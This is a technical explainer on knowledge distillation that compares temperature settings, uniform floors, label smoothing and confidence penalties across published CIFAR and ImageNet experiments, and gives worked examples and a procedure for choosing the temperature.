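The extra attention to truck may help or hurt, depending on how reliable the teacher's lowest logits are. Hinton and colleagues point out that ordinary training barely constrains very negative logits, so they may be mostly noise, but they may also carry useful information about what the teacher has learned. On MNIST, students with at least 300 units in each of their two hidden layers did about equally well at all temperatures above 8, but students with only 30 units per layer did significantly better at temperatures between 2.5 and 4 than at higher or lower ones. A very small student can't reproduce all of the teacher's logits, and a moderate T reduces the influence of the lowest ones.

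At the other extreme, as T approaches 0, both distributions put all their probability on their top class. Kim, Oh and colleagues show that the student then learns only whether its top class agrees with the teacher's. They also trained students at a range of temperatures on CIFAR-100, using the teacher's outputs alone. The teacher was a Wide ResNet called WRN-28-4, where the first number gives the depth and the second the width:

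| Student | Hard labels only | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 20 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-16-2 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| WRN-28-4 | 78.9% | 78.0% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 79.7% | 79.6% |
| WRN-40-6 | 79.1% | 79.7% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 79.8% | 79.8% |

The smallest student gained 2.6 points between T = 1 and the limit, while T hardly mattered for the largest. This is consistent with the MNIST result, because even the smallest student here is a 16-layer network, which is far less limited than one with 30 units per layer. Training directly on the squared difference between logits did slightly better than the limit, by up to 0.45 points. But on data with incorrect labels, a low temperature did better than matching logits directly.

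### Temperatures from 1 to 40

Most earlier studies tried temperatures between 1 and 5, with very small students and teachers trained from scratch. Frank and Davis tested nine values (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 20 and 40) under conditions closer to current practice. Their two main teachers were a ResNet50 and ViT-S, a small Vision Transformer. They fine-tuned both from ImageNet-pretrained weights, for 20 passes over the Pets dataset (37 cat and dog breeds) or 40 over CIFAR-100. The students then trained on the teachers' outputs for much longer, up to 1,024 passes over Pets and 512 over CIFAR-100.

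In the longest runs, accuracy generally rose from T = 1 to T = 10 and then levelled off. These are some of the results, each an average of three runs:

| Student | Student's starting weights | Teacher | Dataset | T = 1 | T = 4 | T = 10 | T = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | Random | ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 84.2% | 84.3% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ResNet18 | Random | ViT-S | CIFAR-100 | 82.4% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
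| MobileViTv2 | Random | ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 82.3% | 83.1% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| MobileViTv2 | Random | ResNet50 | Pets | 88.4% | 89.0% | 89.4% | 89.6% |
| MobileViTv2 | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | ResNet50 | Pets | 93.6% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% |

The gains from a high temperature are modest, and they almost disappear when the student starts from pretrained and fine-tuned weights. Distillation still helped such students. A pretrained ResNet18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100's labels scored 82.3%, and distilling into it from the ResNet50 at T = 20 raised this to 85.4%.

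Frank and Davis also varied the optimiser, the batch size and the length of training. With SGD, low temperatures did substantially better in short runs, but high temperatures overtook them in long ones. Larger batches delayed the crossover. With AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients, temperature mattered much less.

The T² factor may explain part of this. Frank and Davis leave it out of their loss, which doesn't affect the balance between terms because they don't use true labels. But SGD's step size is proportional to the gradient, and under the high-temperature formula, gradients are about one sixteenth as large at T = 40 as at T = 10. At the same learning rate, a student trained at a high temperature therefore learns more slowly and needs more steps to catch up. Larger batches mean fewer steps per pass, which would delay the crossover,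 as observed. AdamW largely cancels the difference in scale. If this explanation is right, restoring the T² factor or tuning the learning rate separately for each T would shrink the advantage of low temperatures in short SGD runs. It doesn't explain why high temperatures eventually do better.

### Class similarity in nearly uniform targets

At T = 10, the average target in Frank and Davis's experiments is almost uniform. The top class leads the others by less than 0.01, and the lowest classes differ from one another by less than 0.0001. Such small differences might suggest that the targets act only as a general penalty on confidence and carry no useful information about which classes are similar.

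To test this, Frank and Davis trained ResNet18 students on label-smoothed targets with the same entropy as the temperature-softened ones. One version used a single smoothing share for the whole dataset, chosen to match the average entropy, and the other used a separate share for each image, chosen to match that image's entropy. In the running example at T = 4, the matched target would be about 0.473 for cat and 0.176 for each of the others, instead of (0.442, 0.268, 0.163, 0.127). It has the same entropy but contains no information about whether a cat looks more like a lynx or a truck.

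The students trained on label-smoothed targets did worse, so the benefit of a high temperature can't come from entropy alone. In a third version, Frank and Davis kept the top few probabilities in place and shuffled the rest among the remaining classes. This preserved the entropy exactly and let them vary how much similarity information remained. They conclude from all the comparisons that students learn a good deal about how the classes are related even from probability differences as small as 0.0001.

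Such small differences can matter because, in the high-temperature formula, a gap of Δ between two probabilities corresponds to a gap of about KTΔ between their logits. With 100 classes and T = 10, a probability difference of 0.0001 corresponds to a logit difference of about 0.1. The student's outputs are flattened in the same way, so the student has to reproduce that logit difference to match the targets.

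The control shows that these teachers, pretrained on ImageNet and then briefly fine-tuned, had learned something useful about similarity. It doesn't show that the information in the lowest probabilities is always good. Frank and Davis also trained the teachers with label smoothing, and researchers disagree about whether high temperatures help or hurt with a smoothed teacher.

### When lower temperatures did better

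As Frank and Davis fine-tuned their teachers for longer, the advantage of high temperatures shrank and the students became less accurate overall. The teachers' outputs moved towards hard labels, and the little probability left for the wrong classes became more evenly spread among them.

Suppose more fine-tuning changed the running example's logits to (9, 0.3, 0.1, 0). At T = 4 the target would be about (0.754, 0.086, 0.081, 0.079), which is close to ordinary label smoothing. Raising T further would flatten the target but wouldn't restore the information about the similarity between cat and lynx. In the entropy-matched control, label smoothing worked best when matched to T = 1, which is consistent with low temperatures catching up with higher ones as the teacher's outputs become more like smoothed labels. For teachers trained from scratch, T = 1 was often best.

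The best temperature also depended on the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 broad classes, accuracy tended to rise with T, as it did on Pets and CIFAR-100. On Cars, a dataset of specific car models, accuracy fell as T rose. Frank and Davis suspected that the ImageNet teachers hadn't learned how the car models were related, because ImageNet has only general vehicle classes such as "passenger car" and "pickup".

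They tested the idea on two new bird datasets. One used ImageNet's own bird classes with new photographs. The other replaced general classes with more specific ones, such as black-billed magpie and green magpie in place of magpie. Both had 52 classes, with 30 training and 20 test images per class. Accuracy rose with T on the first dataset and fell on the second, as it had on Cars.

The comparison supports the explanation, but it covers only one pair of models, a ResNet50 teacher and a ResNet18 student, and each test set has only 1,040 images. The more specific classes may also be harder to tell apart for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Still, high temperatures helped on Pets, which also has closely related classes, many of them in ImageNet, so fine distinctions don't always call for low temperatures.

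Two other studies don't fit this pattern well. Kim, Oh and colleagues trained their teacher on CIFAR-100 with ordinary cross-entropy, much as Frank and Davis trained their from-scratch teachers, yet its smallest student did best at very high temperatures. Medina and colleagues fine-tuned four ImageNet-pretrained teachers on CIFAR-100, where a high T should work best according to Frank and Davis's account, but T = 2 gave the most accurate student with every teacher. They tested values from 2 to 10, and accuracy was 0.3 to 1.3 points lower at T = 10 than at T = 2. Both Medina and colleagues and Frank and Davis trained their students on blended images, so blending alone can't explain the disagreement. The length of fine-tuning or distillation might explain it, since Frank and Davis found that both shift the best temperature.

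Medina and colleagues also measured calibration and found that the students' average confidence fell by 2 to 4 points between T = 2 and T = 10, so T does affect real students' confidence somewhat. With three teachers, the lower confidence reduced the ECE, for example from 0.050 to 0.037. The fourth teacher's student was already underconfident at T = 2, with 77.5% average confidence and 81.1% accuracy, and its ECE rose from 0.036 to 0.067. With all four teachers, ECE was higher at T = 4 than at T = 2, although the paper describes it as falling steadily with temperature.

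### Softening only the teacher

Zheng and Yang tested a variant called transformed teacher matching, which divides only the teacher's logits by T:

L = H(y, q) + β · KL(p(T) ‖ q)

Here q is the student's ordinary output at temperature 1. Because q_k(T) is proportional to q_k raised to 1/T, the new soft term can be rewritten in terms of the old one:

KL(p(T) ‖ q) = T · KL(p(T) ‖ q(T)) − (T − 1) · H_{1/T}(q) + constant

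The constant doesn't depend on the student. H_{1/T}(q) is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, where the entropy of order α is log(Σ q_k^α) / (1 − α). It approaches ordinary entropy as α approaches 1 and, like ordinary entropy, is larger for flatter distributions. Softening only the teacher is therefore the same as standard distillation plus a reward for spread-out outputs, and the reward grows with T.

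At T = 4, transformed teacher matching lowers the half-trained student's cat logit, whereas standard distillation raises it. The soft term's gradient in transformed teacher matching is q_k − p_k(T), which is 0.092 for cat, −0.072 for lynx, 0.034 for dog and −0.054 for truck. The cat gradient is positive because the student already gives cat 0.534, above the target of 0.442.

With this method, T directly controls the student's confidence, so a student that matched this target perfectly would be 44% confident in cat when deployed, even though the teacher is 86% confident. True labels change this very little at the usual weights. Zheng and Yang compare the methods at T = 4 with λ = 0.9, which corresponds to β = 36, and the best output for a correctly labelled cat is still only 0.457. If the teacher's top class is right 73% of the time, as in the earlier calibration example, such a student would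 be badly underconfident.

Zheng and Yang's measurements are consistent with this. Students trained with transformed teacher matching had much higher output entropy than students trained with standard distillation. Compared with a ResNet20 trained on hard labels, one trained with standard distillation had lower average entropy at T = 4 and higher average entropy at T = 1. Raising T in standard distillation to make a student less confident may therefore have the opposite effect.

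The method beat standard distillation on all 13 of Zheng and Yang's teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-100, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. But the comparison gives the new method an advantage, because Zheng and Yang chose T and β separately for different pairs. Their scores for standard distillation probably come from an earlier benchmark with fixed settings, since they match those in other papers to two decimal places. Frank and Davis tried separate temperatures for teacher and student in preliminary experiments and saw no significant improvement.

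Zheng and Yang argue that softening the teacher improves its estimate of the true class probabilities, which are the ideal target in the theory that Morad and colleagues build on. If that were the whole explanation, the best T would be the calibration temperature (1.5 in the earlier example) rather than a value chosen for the student's accuracy. Another explanation, based on the Rényi term, is that the student benefits from a confidence penalty.

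### A different temperature for each example

A single temperature T softens some targets much more than others. Luong, Vo and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* that the entropy of softened targets on CIFAR-100 ranged from below 2 nats to about 4.5, out of a maximum of 4.6. Some targets were still close to hard labels, and others were nearly uniform.

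The CIST method gives each example its own teacher and student temperatures. The teacher's temperature is its largest logit divided by a constant ρ, and the student's is its largest logit in absolute value divided by the same ρ. Confident predictions therefore get a higher temperature, which makes the entropies more similar across examples. CIST multiplies the soft term by the product of the two temperatures instead of by T².

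Separate temperatures also change what the student learns about confidence. If every student logit doubles, the student's temperature doubles too, so its softened output doesn't change. Apart from the multiplying factor, the soft term therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the student's logits, and the teacher's confidence passes to the student much less directly. The student still learns how the teacher's logits compare with one another.

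A weakness of the rule is that it depends on the average logit, which has no effect on the softmax probabilities. With ρ = 3, the running example's largest logit of 5 gives a temperature of 1.67. Subtracting the average of 2.25 from every logit leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged but lowers the temperature to 0.92, which sharpens the target. This may not matter much in practice, since the teacher used by Kim, Oh and colleagues had logits that summed to almost zero. Centring the logits first would remove the problem.

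On ten CIFAR-100 pairs, CIST raised accuracy by 1.1 to 3.6 points over standard distillation. For the pair with the largest gain, Luong, Vo and colleagues tested the new temperatures separately from the example weights that the multiplying factor produces. Standard distillation scored 73.3%, the weights alone 74.4%, the temperatures alone 76.5%, and both together 77.0%. Most of the gain on this pair came from the temperatures. But transformed teacher matching, which uses a fixed temperature, reached 76.2% on the same pair, so much of the gain may not require a separate temperature for each example.

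Another of their experiments raises the same doubt. They increased T from 4 to 5 for only the 5% of training images with the lowest-entropy targets, which improved students by 0.2 to 0.7 points across four pairs. Replacing the same targets with hard labels, the opposite of softening, improved students by 0.1 to 0.9 points and did better than extra softening on three of the four pairs. The baseline scores are again identical to Zheng and Yang's. If they come from an earlier benchmark, some of these small gains could reflect differences between training runs.

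Aizawa and Hayashi (2026), in *Temperature-Adaptive Transformed Teacher Matching*, set each example's temperature by a different rule. They soften only the teacher and periodically adjust T to bring the target closer to the student's current output. The adjustment stops when

1/T = Cov(s, z) / Var(z)

where the covariance and variance are taken across classes, weighted by the softened target. This is the slope of a regression of the student's logits on the teacher's. For the half-trained student in the running example, it gives a T of about 2.9.

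Their gains were smaller. Accuracy across 13 CIFAR-100 pairs changed by −0.2 to +1.1 points compared with their own runs of transformed teacher matching, usually by less than half a point. It changed by −0.5 to +0.3 points compared with Zheng and Yang's published scores for the same method. The gain on ImageNet was 0.2 points, from a single run.

The two rules tend to adjust temperatures in opposite directions. CIST uses higher temperatures on images where the teacher is confident, which are usually easy ones, while Aizawa and Hayashi's method uses higher temperatures on images where the student has a higher loss. Both papers report improvements, so neither result is strong evidence for that paper's explanation of which examples need more softening.

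Published scores don't show a clear winner either. The weighted version of transformed teacher matching gives more weight to examples with flatter targets. CIST beat it by 0.05 to 0.9 points on the seven CIFAR-100 pairs that both papers tested, but lost to it by 0.2 and 0.3 points on the two ImageNet pairs. Frank and Davis's seven variants included methods that adjust the temperature during training, rescale each example's logits or weight examples by entropy, but not CIST or transformed teacher matching. Their finding that no variant consistently won therefore doesn't cover those two methods. But it shows that gains measured against a standard benchmark can disappear with stronger teachers, larger students and longer training.

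### Choosing T

A developer can choose T as follows.

1. If the teacher is overconfident, apply a calibration temperature to it before trying different values of T.

2. Start with the same fixed T for teacher and student, and multiply the soft term by T². With SGD this is worth doing even without true labels, because otherwise each temperature also changes the effective learning rate.

3. Try 1, 2, 4, 10 and 20. Neighbouring values usually give similar results, so a finer search is rarely worth the compute. If there is only time for two or three runs, begin with 4 and 10 for a pretrained teacher that had little fine-tuning and whose classes were mostly in its pretraining data. Begin with 1 and 4 if the teacher trained from scratch, had long fine-tuning, or has to distinguish classes more specific than those it saw in pretraining. For a student that is far too small to copy its teacher, try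 2.5 to 4. These are only starting points, as the results of Medina and colleagues and of Kim, Oh and colleagues show. For language models, where T = 1 is the usual default, Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, got their best results with the standard KL loss at about 2.5 to 3.5.

4. Train each student for the full planned length, or at least check that the ranking of temperatures has stopped changing. Short trials with SGD can favour a low T that would lose in the final run.

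5. Compare the students on validation data at temperature 1, using accuracy, or cross-entropy if their probabilities matter. Repeat the best two or three settings with different random seeds, since many of the differences are only a few tenths of a point. If several temperatures do equally well, take the lowest, which relies least on the teacher's noisiest logits.

6. Train one more student on label-smoothed targets with the same entropy. If it does as well as the best student so far, the teacher's probabilities on the wrong classes aren't helping, and a teacher with less fine-tuning or more relevant pretraining is likely to help more than another value of T.

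7. Try softening only the teacher, or using a separate temperature for each example, once there is a well-tuned fixed T to compare against. Then check the final student's calibration and, if necessary, fit a calibration temperature to it. After transformed teacher matching, that temperature may well be below 1.

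## Adding a uniform floor or a confidence penalty

Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between a teacher's logits but doesn't limit how large they can be. If a teacher's top logit is 20 above all the others, a calibration temperature of 1.5 still leaves a gap of 13.3, and each other class gets less than two millionths of the probability. Mixing the target with the uniform distribution guarantees every class a fixed minimum probability, called the uniform floor. A confidence penalty changes the student's loss rather than the target.

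### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is a uniform floor applied to hard labels. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* replaces the hard label y with

ỹ = (1 − ε) · y + ε · u

where u is the uniform distribution, which gives each class 1/K, and ε is the smoothing share. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. On average, this is the same as swapping the label for a randomly drawn class one time in ten. On ImageNet, ε = 0.1 lowered the paper's error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

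Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the loss splits into two parts:

H(ỹ, q) = (1 − ε) · H(y, q) + ε · H(u, q) = (1 − ε) · H(y, q) + ε · KL(u ‖ q) + ε · log K

The last term is a constant, so label smoothing is ordinary training at a slightly lower weight, plus a penalty on the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the student's output. That divergence equals −log K − (1/K) Σ log q_k, which grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero.

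The loss is lowest when q equals ỹ. At that point, the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by

log[(1 − ε + ε/K) / (ε/K)] = log(K(1 − ε)/ε + 1)

For K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the best gap is log 91, or about 4.5. With a thousand classes it is about 9.1, because the same ε is divided among more classes. With hard labels it is infinite.

The smoothed loss is the ordinary loss plus ε · (s_y − s̄), where s_y is the student's logit for the true class and s̄ is the average of all its logits. In the running example, doubling the logits reduces the ordinary loss on a cat from 0.149 to 0.019, but raises the smoothed loss with ε = 0.1 from 0.424 to 0.569.

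As a side effect, this extra term pushes the true class's logit down whether or not the student ranks that class first. Suppose the input is a lynx and the half-trained student's logits are (2, 1, 1, 0). The hard label gives a gradient of −0.803 on lynx and 0.534 on cat. Smoothing weakens these to −0.728 and 0.509, so the student corrects its mistake more slowly. *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates the term into a part that restrains confidence when the prediction is right and a part that reinforces the error when it is wrong. Its alternative penalises the student's largest logit instead of the true class's.

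### The same floor under a teacher's targets

Mixing a teacher's soft target p with the uniform distribution u over K classes gives p̃ = (1 − ε) · p + ε · u. Each class then gets a probability of at least ε/K and at most 1 − ε + ε/K.

The floor treats the wrong classes quite differently from a temperature. At T = 4, the running example's target for cat is 0.442. A floor reaches the same value with ε of about 0.686:

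| Target | Cat | Lynx | Dog | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 0.862 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Temperature, T = 4 | 0.442 | 0.268 | 0.163 | 0.127 |
| Floor, ε = 0.686 | 0.442 | 0.208 | 0.176 | 0.173 |

Lynx is still 2.1 times as probable as truck with the temperature, but only 1.2 times with the floor, which also makes dog and truck almost equal. The floor multiplies every difference between probabilities by 1 − ε, which is 0.314 here, so the difference of 0.010 between dog and truck shrinks to 0.003. Temperature instead divides the log-ratios, which enlarges small differences among improbable classes.

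A student that perfectly matches the T = 4 target in standard distillation is 86% confident in cat when deployed, but one that matches the floored target at T = 1 is 44% confident. The floor directly changes the student's final confidence, so a developer has to consider this effect when choosing ε. An ε of 0.686 would make almost any student badly underconfident.

In the earlier example of 100 photographs, the teacher's first to fourth choices were correct 73, 19, 5 and 3 times. A floor with ε = 0.215 lowers the teacher's confidence to the correct 0.73, but the full target becomes (0.730, 0.145, 0.066, 0.058), which gives lynx too little probability and truck about twice what it should have. The calibration temperature of 1.5 gives (0.731, 0.193, 0.051, 0.026), which is much closer to the observed frequencies. Temperature suits this teacher because its logits are too large by a common factor.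 A floor would suit a teacher that is usually well calibrated but whose answer is unrelated to the image on some fraction ε of inputs, with the correct class on those inputs equally likely to be any of the K.

The order matters when a developer combines a uniform floor with temperature. With a floor of 0.1 and T = 4, if the developer softens the teacher's output before adding the floor, a perfectly matched student ends up 83.6% confident in cat, compared with 80.1% for the same floor at T = 1. The student's largest possible logit gap also quadruples, because its logits are multiplied by 4 when it returns to temperature 1. The developer can keep the intended floor by mixing in the uniform distribution at T = 1, taking logarithms, and dividing those by T.

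### The confidence penalty

*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* adds a different term to the ordinary loss:

L = −log q_y − β · H(q)

Since H(q) = log K − KL(q ‖ u), rewarding entropy is the same as penalising KL(q ‖ u). Label smoothing penalises KL(u ‖ q), so the two methods differ in the direction of the divergence. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of label smoothing's KL term, which should be a plus.)

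The direction determines which outputs each method discourages. Compare the teacher's usual output with one that is split almost evenly between cat and lynx:

| Output | KL(q ‖ u), confidence penalty | KL(u ‖ q), label smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.862, 0.117, 0.016, 0.006) | 0.91 | 1.51 |
| (0.500, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001) | 0.68 | 2.42 |

The confidence penalty is lower for the second output because it depends on how spread out the probabilities are overall. Under this penalty, a student can rule out dog and truck while remaining unsure about the two cats. Label smoothing penalises the second output more because two of its probabilities are close to zero.

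With two classes and a hard label, let q be the probability of the true class. The derivative of the loss is −1/q + β · log(q/(1 − q)), so the best q satisfies

log(q/(1 − q)) = 1/(βq)

The left side is the logit gap, so this optimum is finite too. The same equation for the gap holds with more classes, since entropy is highest when the wrong classes share the remainder equally. For two classes, these settings give the same optimum:

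| Best confidence | Smoothing share ε | Penalty weight β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Label smoothing and a confidence penalty can have the same optimum but behave differently during training. For two classes, label smoothing adds a constant ε/2 to the gradient on the logit gap x. The confidence penalty adds β · x · q(1 − q), where q is the student's confidence. This term is largest when q is about 82% and approaches zero as q approaches 1. For a student with a gap of 8, or 99.97% confidence, smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces the gap with a net gradient of about 0.05, while a confidence penalty with the same optimum (β = 0.36) gives 0.0006. A confidence penalty therefore works well for preventing overconfidence but is slow to correct it once it has developed.

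When the target is a teacher's output, the penalty preserves more class-similarity information than a floor does. Setting the gradient of H(p, q) − β · H(q) to zero gives q_k · (1 + β · (log q_k + H(q))) = p_k. Solving this for the running example with β = 0.25, and choosing the other two methods' settings to give cat the same probability, produces these students:

| Method | Cat | Lynx | Dog | Truck |
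| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration temperature, τ = 1.325 | 0.773 | 0.171 | 0.038 | 0.018 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.25 | 0.773 | 0.161 | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| Uniform floor, ε = 0.144 | 0.773 | 0.136 | 0.050 | 0.041 |

The confidence penalty gives a result much closer to that of a temperature than to that of a uniform floor, but β is hard to choose in advance, as the paper's experiments show.

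Those 2017 experiments compared both methods on six benchmarks, using ordinary labels and no teacher. Nearly all the baselines already used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

| Benchmark | Measure | Neither | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Error | 1.28% | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% |
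| Penn Treebank, language modelling | Perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| WMT'14, English to German | BLEU (higher is better) | 23.4 | 23.5 | 23.4 |
| TIMIT, speech | Phoneme error | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% |
| Wall Street Journal, speech | Word error | 14.2% | 11.3% | 12.7% |

The confidence penalty did clearly better than label smoothing in language modelling, but smoothing did better in speech recognition. The two were close on images, and on CIFAR-10 the penalty stopped helping once the training images were randomly altered to add variety. In translation, each method added more than a point of BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) without dropout, but almost nothing with it. This suggests that the methods partly replace other forms of regularisation.

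The best smoothing share was 0.1 for nearly every task, while the best β ranged from 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to 2.5 in translation. With ten classes, the optimal confidence is 48% at β = 1, the best value on MNIST, but 99.96% at β = 0.1, so the CIFAR-10 gain can't have come from a meaningful cap on confidence. The smallest β tested on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, so a weaker penalty might have done as well.

The paper suggests two refinements, which are increasing β during training and applying the penalty only when entropy drops below a threshold. The threshold made training converge faster in early trials, but it adds another setting to tune. In distillation, it would also avoid penalizing outputs that are already spread out.

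### Noisy labels

If each label has a probability ρ of flipping to another class at random, the average label is already smoothed, with a weight of α = Kρ/(K − 1) on the uniform distribution over the K classes. With ten classes and 20% noise, α is 0.222. Label smoothing adds to that uniform floor, so it might seem an odd remedy for wrong labels.

Label smoothing still helps when some training labels are wrong. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, gave 20% of training images a random label and tested on clean ones. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 raised a 32-layer ResNet's accuracy from 57.1% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the best value, ε = 0.2, raised accuracy from 70.9% to 71.6%.

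The gain comes from memorising less. On the mislabelled training images in CIFAR-100, the network without smoothing predicted the wrong label it had been given 17.9% of the time and the true class 39.9% of the time. With ε = 0.2, the figures were 8.3% and 53.0%. Lukasik and colleagues explain this as shrinkage of the weights. For a linear model trained with squared error on centred data, smoothing multiplies all the weights by 1 − ε, much as weight decay does. In a two-class simulation, they mislabelled 5% of one class, which moved the decision boundary towards that class. Both smoothing and an explicit penalty on the weights moved it back.

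Calibration benefited much less than accuracy. For the CIFAR-100 network, ε = 0.1 reduced the ECE only from 0.111 to 0.108, and ε = 0.2 raised it to 0.156.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, ask how much smoothing is best at a given noise level. Let r* be the best share on clean labels. Random noise preserves a fraction 1 − α of the original label, and smoothing with share r preserves 1 − r of what is left. The combination matches the ideal when (1 − r)(1 − α) = 1 − r*, or

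r = (r* − α) / (1 − α)

The best share therefore falls as noise increases, and becomes negative once α exceeds r*. With ten classes and r* = 0.1, it is negative above 9% noise. At 20% noise the formula gives r = −0.157, which turns a hard label into a target of 1.141 for the labelled class and −0.016 for each of the other nine.

Negative smoothing gives the target entries above 1 and below 0, so it is no longer a probability distribution. The loss falls as the student becomes more confident in the labelled class and lowers the probabilities of the others. It has no lower limit, because the student can always push a wrong class's probability closer to zero. Wei and colleagues therefore often begin with ordinary training and switch to negative smoothing later.

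Their CIFAR results, with randomly flipped labels, only partly follow the formula:

| Dataset and noise | No smoothing | Best positive share | Best negative share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, none | 91.4% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 85.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 75.3% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 48.0% | 54.3% | 58.4% |
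| CIFAR-100, 60% | 38.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% |

As predicted, negative smoothing does better than positive smoothing at 40% noise and above. At 20% on CIFAR-10, the two tie, and both beat no smoothing by almost four points. The formula describes average labels, which a network would learn from unlimited data. A real network also memorises individual wrong labels, and positive smoothing reduces this. Some of the gains may also come from the procedure, because Wei and colleagues report the better result of training from scratch and training from a warmed-up network for the smoothed runs. This could explain why both kinds of smoothing beat no smoothing even on clean labels.

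Lukasik and colleagues had tested a method very similar to negative smoothing, called backward correction, which subtracts a uniform share from the labels to undo the noise. A small correction lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 57.1% to 53.9%, and only large ones helped. The best negative shares in the later paper are also large, usually −4 or −6, far beyond what the formula recommends. Seeing no benefit from a mildly negative share therefore doesn't rule out the method, but the theory offers little guidance for shares this large.

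If the noise rate is known, forward correction is often better than either. It mixes the uniform distribution into the student's output during training and compares the mixture with the noisy label. The student can then be confident in the clean class without being penalised for the noise. On ImageNet with 20% noise, forward correction reached 73.4%, against 71.6% for the best smoothing. Methods built specifically for noisy labels can do better still. One of these, ELR, scored 60.5% on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise in the comparison by Wei and colleagues.

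These results may not carry over directly to distillation, because a teacher's mistakes aren't random flips. A teacher that confuses lynxes with cats rarely confuses them with trucks, so a uniform floor puts much of the extra probability on implausible classes. When Wei and colleagues flipped CIFAR-10 labels unevenly between classes, the best positive share reached 90.5% accuracy at 20% noise, compared with 89.7% for the best negative share. At 30% noise, the best negative share was ahead by less than half a point.

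A teacher trained on noisy labels may also have already learned a floor from them. If it learned the average labels of a ten-class dataset with 20% noise, it would give the right class a probability of only 0.8, even on unambiguous images. Adding another floor would move its outputs further from the correct probabilities. This is another reason to check on clean labels whether a teacher is overconfident or underconfident before adding a floor.

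Lukasik and colleagues distilled teachers trained on noisy labels into students trained with smoothing. Smoothing barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-100, which went from 64.0% to 63.8% for one network and from 64.3% to 64.5% for another. On CIFAR-10, the reported accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.7% and from 78.0% to 87.0%, but these gains may reflect the combined benefit of distillation and smoothing, because the two starting scores match, to two decimal places, those the paper reports for networks trained without a teacher.

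### Is distillation only label smoothing?

If a floor without a teacher gave the same benefit as distillation, the teacher would be an unnecessary expense. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, argue that much of the benefit is indeed of this kind. Their formal argument puts the two losses side by side:

Label smoothing: (1 − ε) · H(y, q) + ε · KL(u ‖ q)

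Distillation: (1 − λ) · H(y, q) + λ · KL(p(T) ‖ q(T))

Distillation can be seen as a learned form of label smoothing in which the teacher's output replaces the uniform distribution. A high temperature brings that output closer to uniform.

Their experiments are more persuasive than the formula. On CIFAR-100, a MobileNetV2 student scored 68.4% alone and 71.1% with a fully trained ResNet18 as its teacher. The student still reached 70.7% when the ResNet18 had made only one pass over the data and was 15.5% accurate. A ResNet18 also improved by 1.4 points when it learned from the weaker MobileNetV2.

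They then removed the teacher. Their virtual teacher gives the correct class 0.99 and divides the rest equally, so it contains no class-similarity information, and they soften it with a temperature of 20 or more. These are the gains over training on hard labels:

| Student and dataset | Real teacher | Virtual teacher | Label smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | +2.67 | +2.50 | +0.94 |
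| ShuffleNetV2, CIFAR-100 | +1.71 | +1.75 | +0.49 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | +1.32 | +1.49 | +1.39 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | +1.47 | +1.41 | +1.18 |
| ShuffleNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | +0.68 | +0.42 | +0.11 |
| ResNet50, Tiny ImageNet | +0.68 | +0.45 | +0.16 |

The virtual teacher did about as well as a real one on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on Tiny ImageNet. This is good evidence that, with these networks, a target can help without containing similarity information. But ordinary label smoothing gained much less than distillation in four of the six rows, which fits poorly with the claim that the two are the same.

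The virtual teacher is also less soft than it looks. With 100 classes, its logit gap is log 9,801, or about 9.2. At T = 20 the target is nearly uniform, with 1.6% for the correct class and 1.0% for each of the others. But the student's logits are also divided by 20 in training, so a student that matched the target would be 99% confident when deployed. The virtual teacher therefore steers the student towards one fixed pattern of logits, with a limited gap and equal values for all the wrong classes, rather than towards low confidence.

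Another possible interpretation of the experiment with the barely trained teacher is that the teacher's wrong answers still contained useful information about which classes are similar. Its accuracy of 15.5% is more than fifteen times what guessing would achieve with 100 classes, so it may have learned to tell animals from vehicles.

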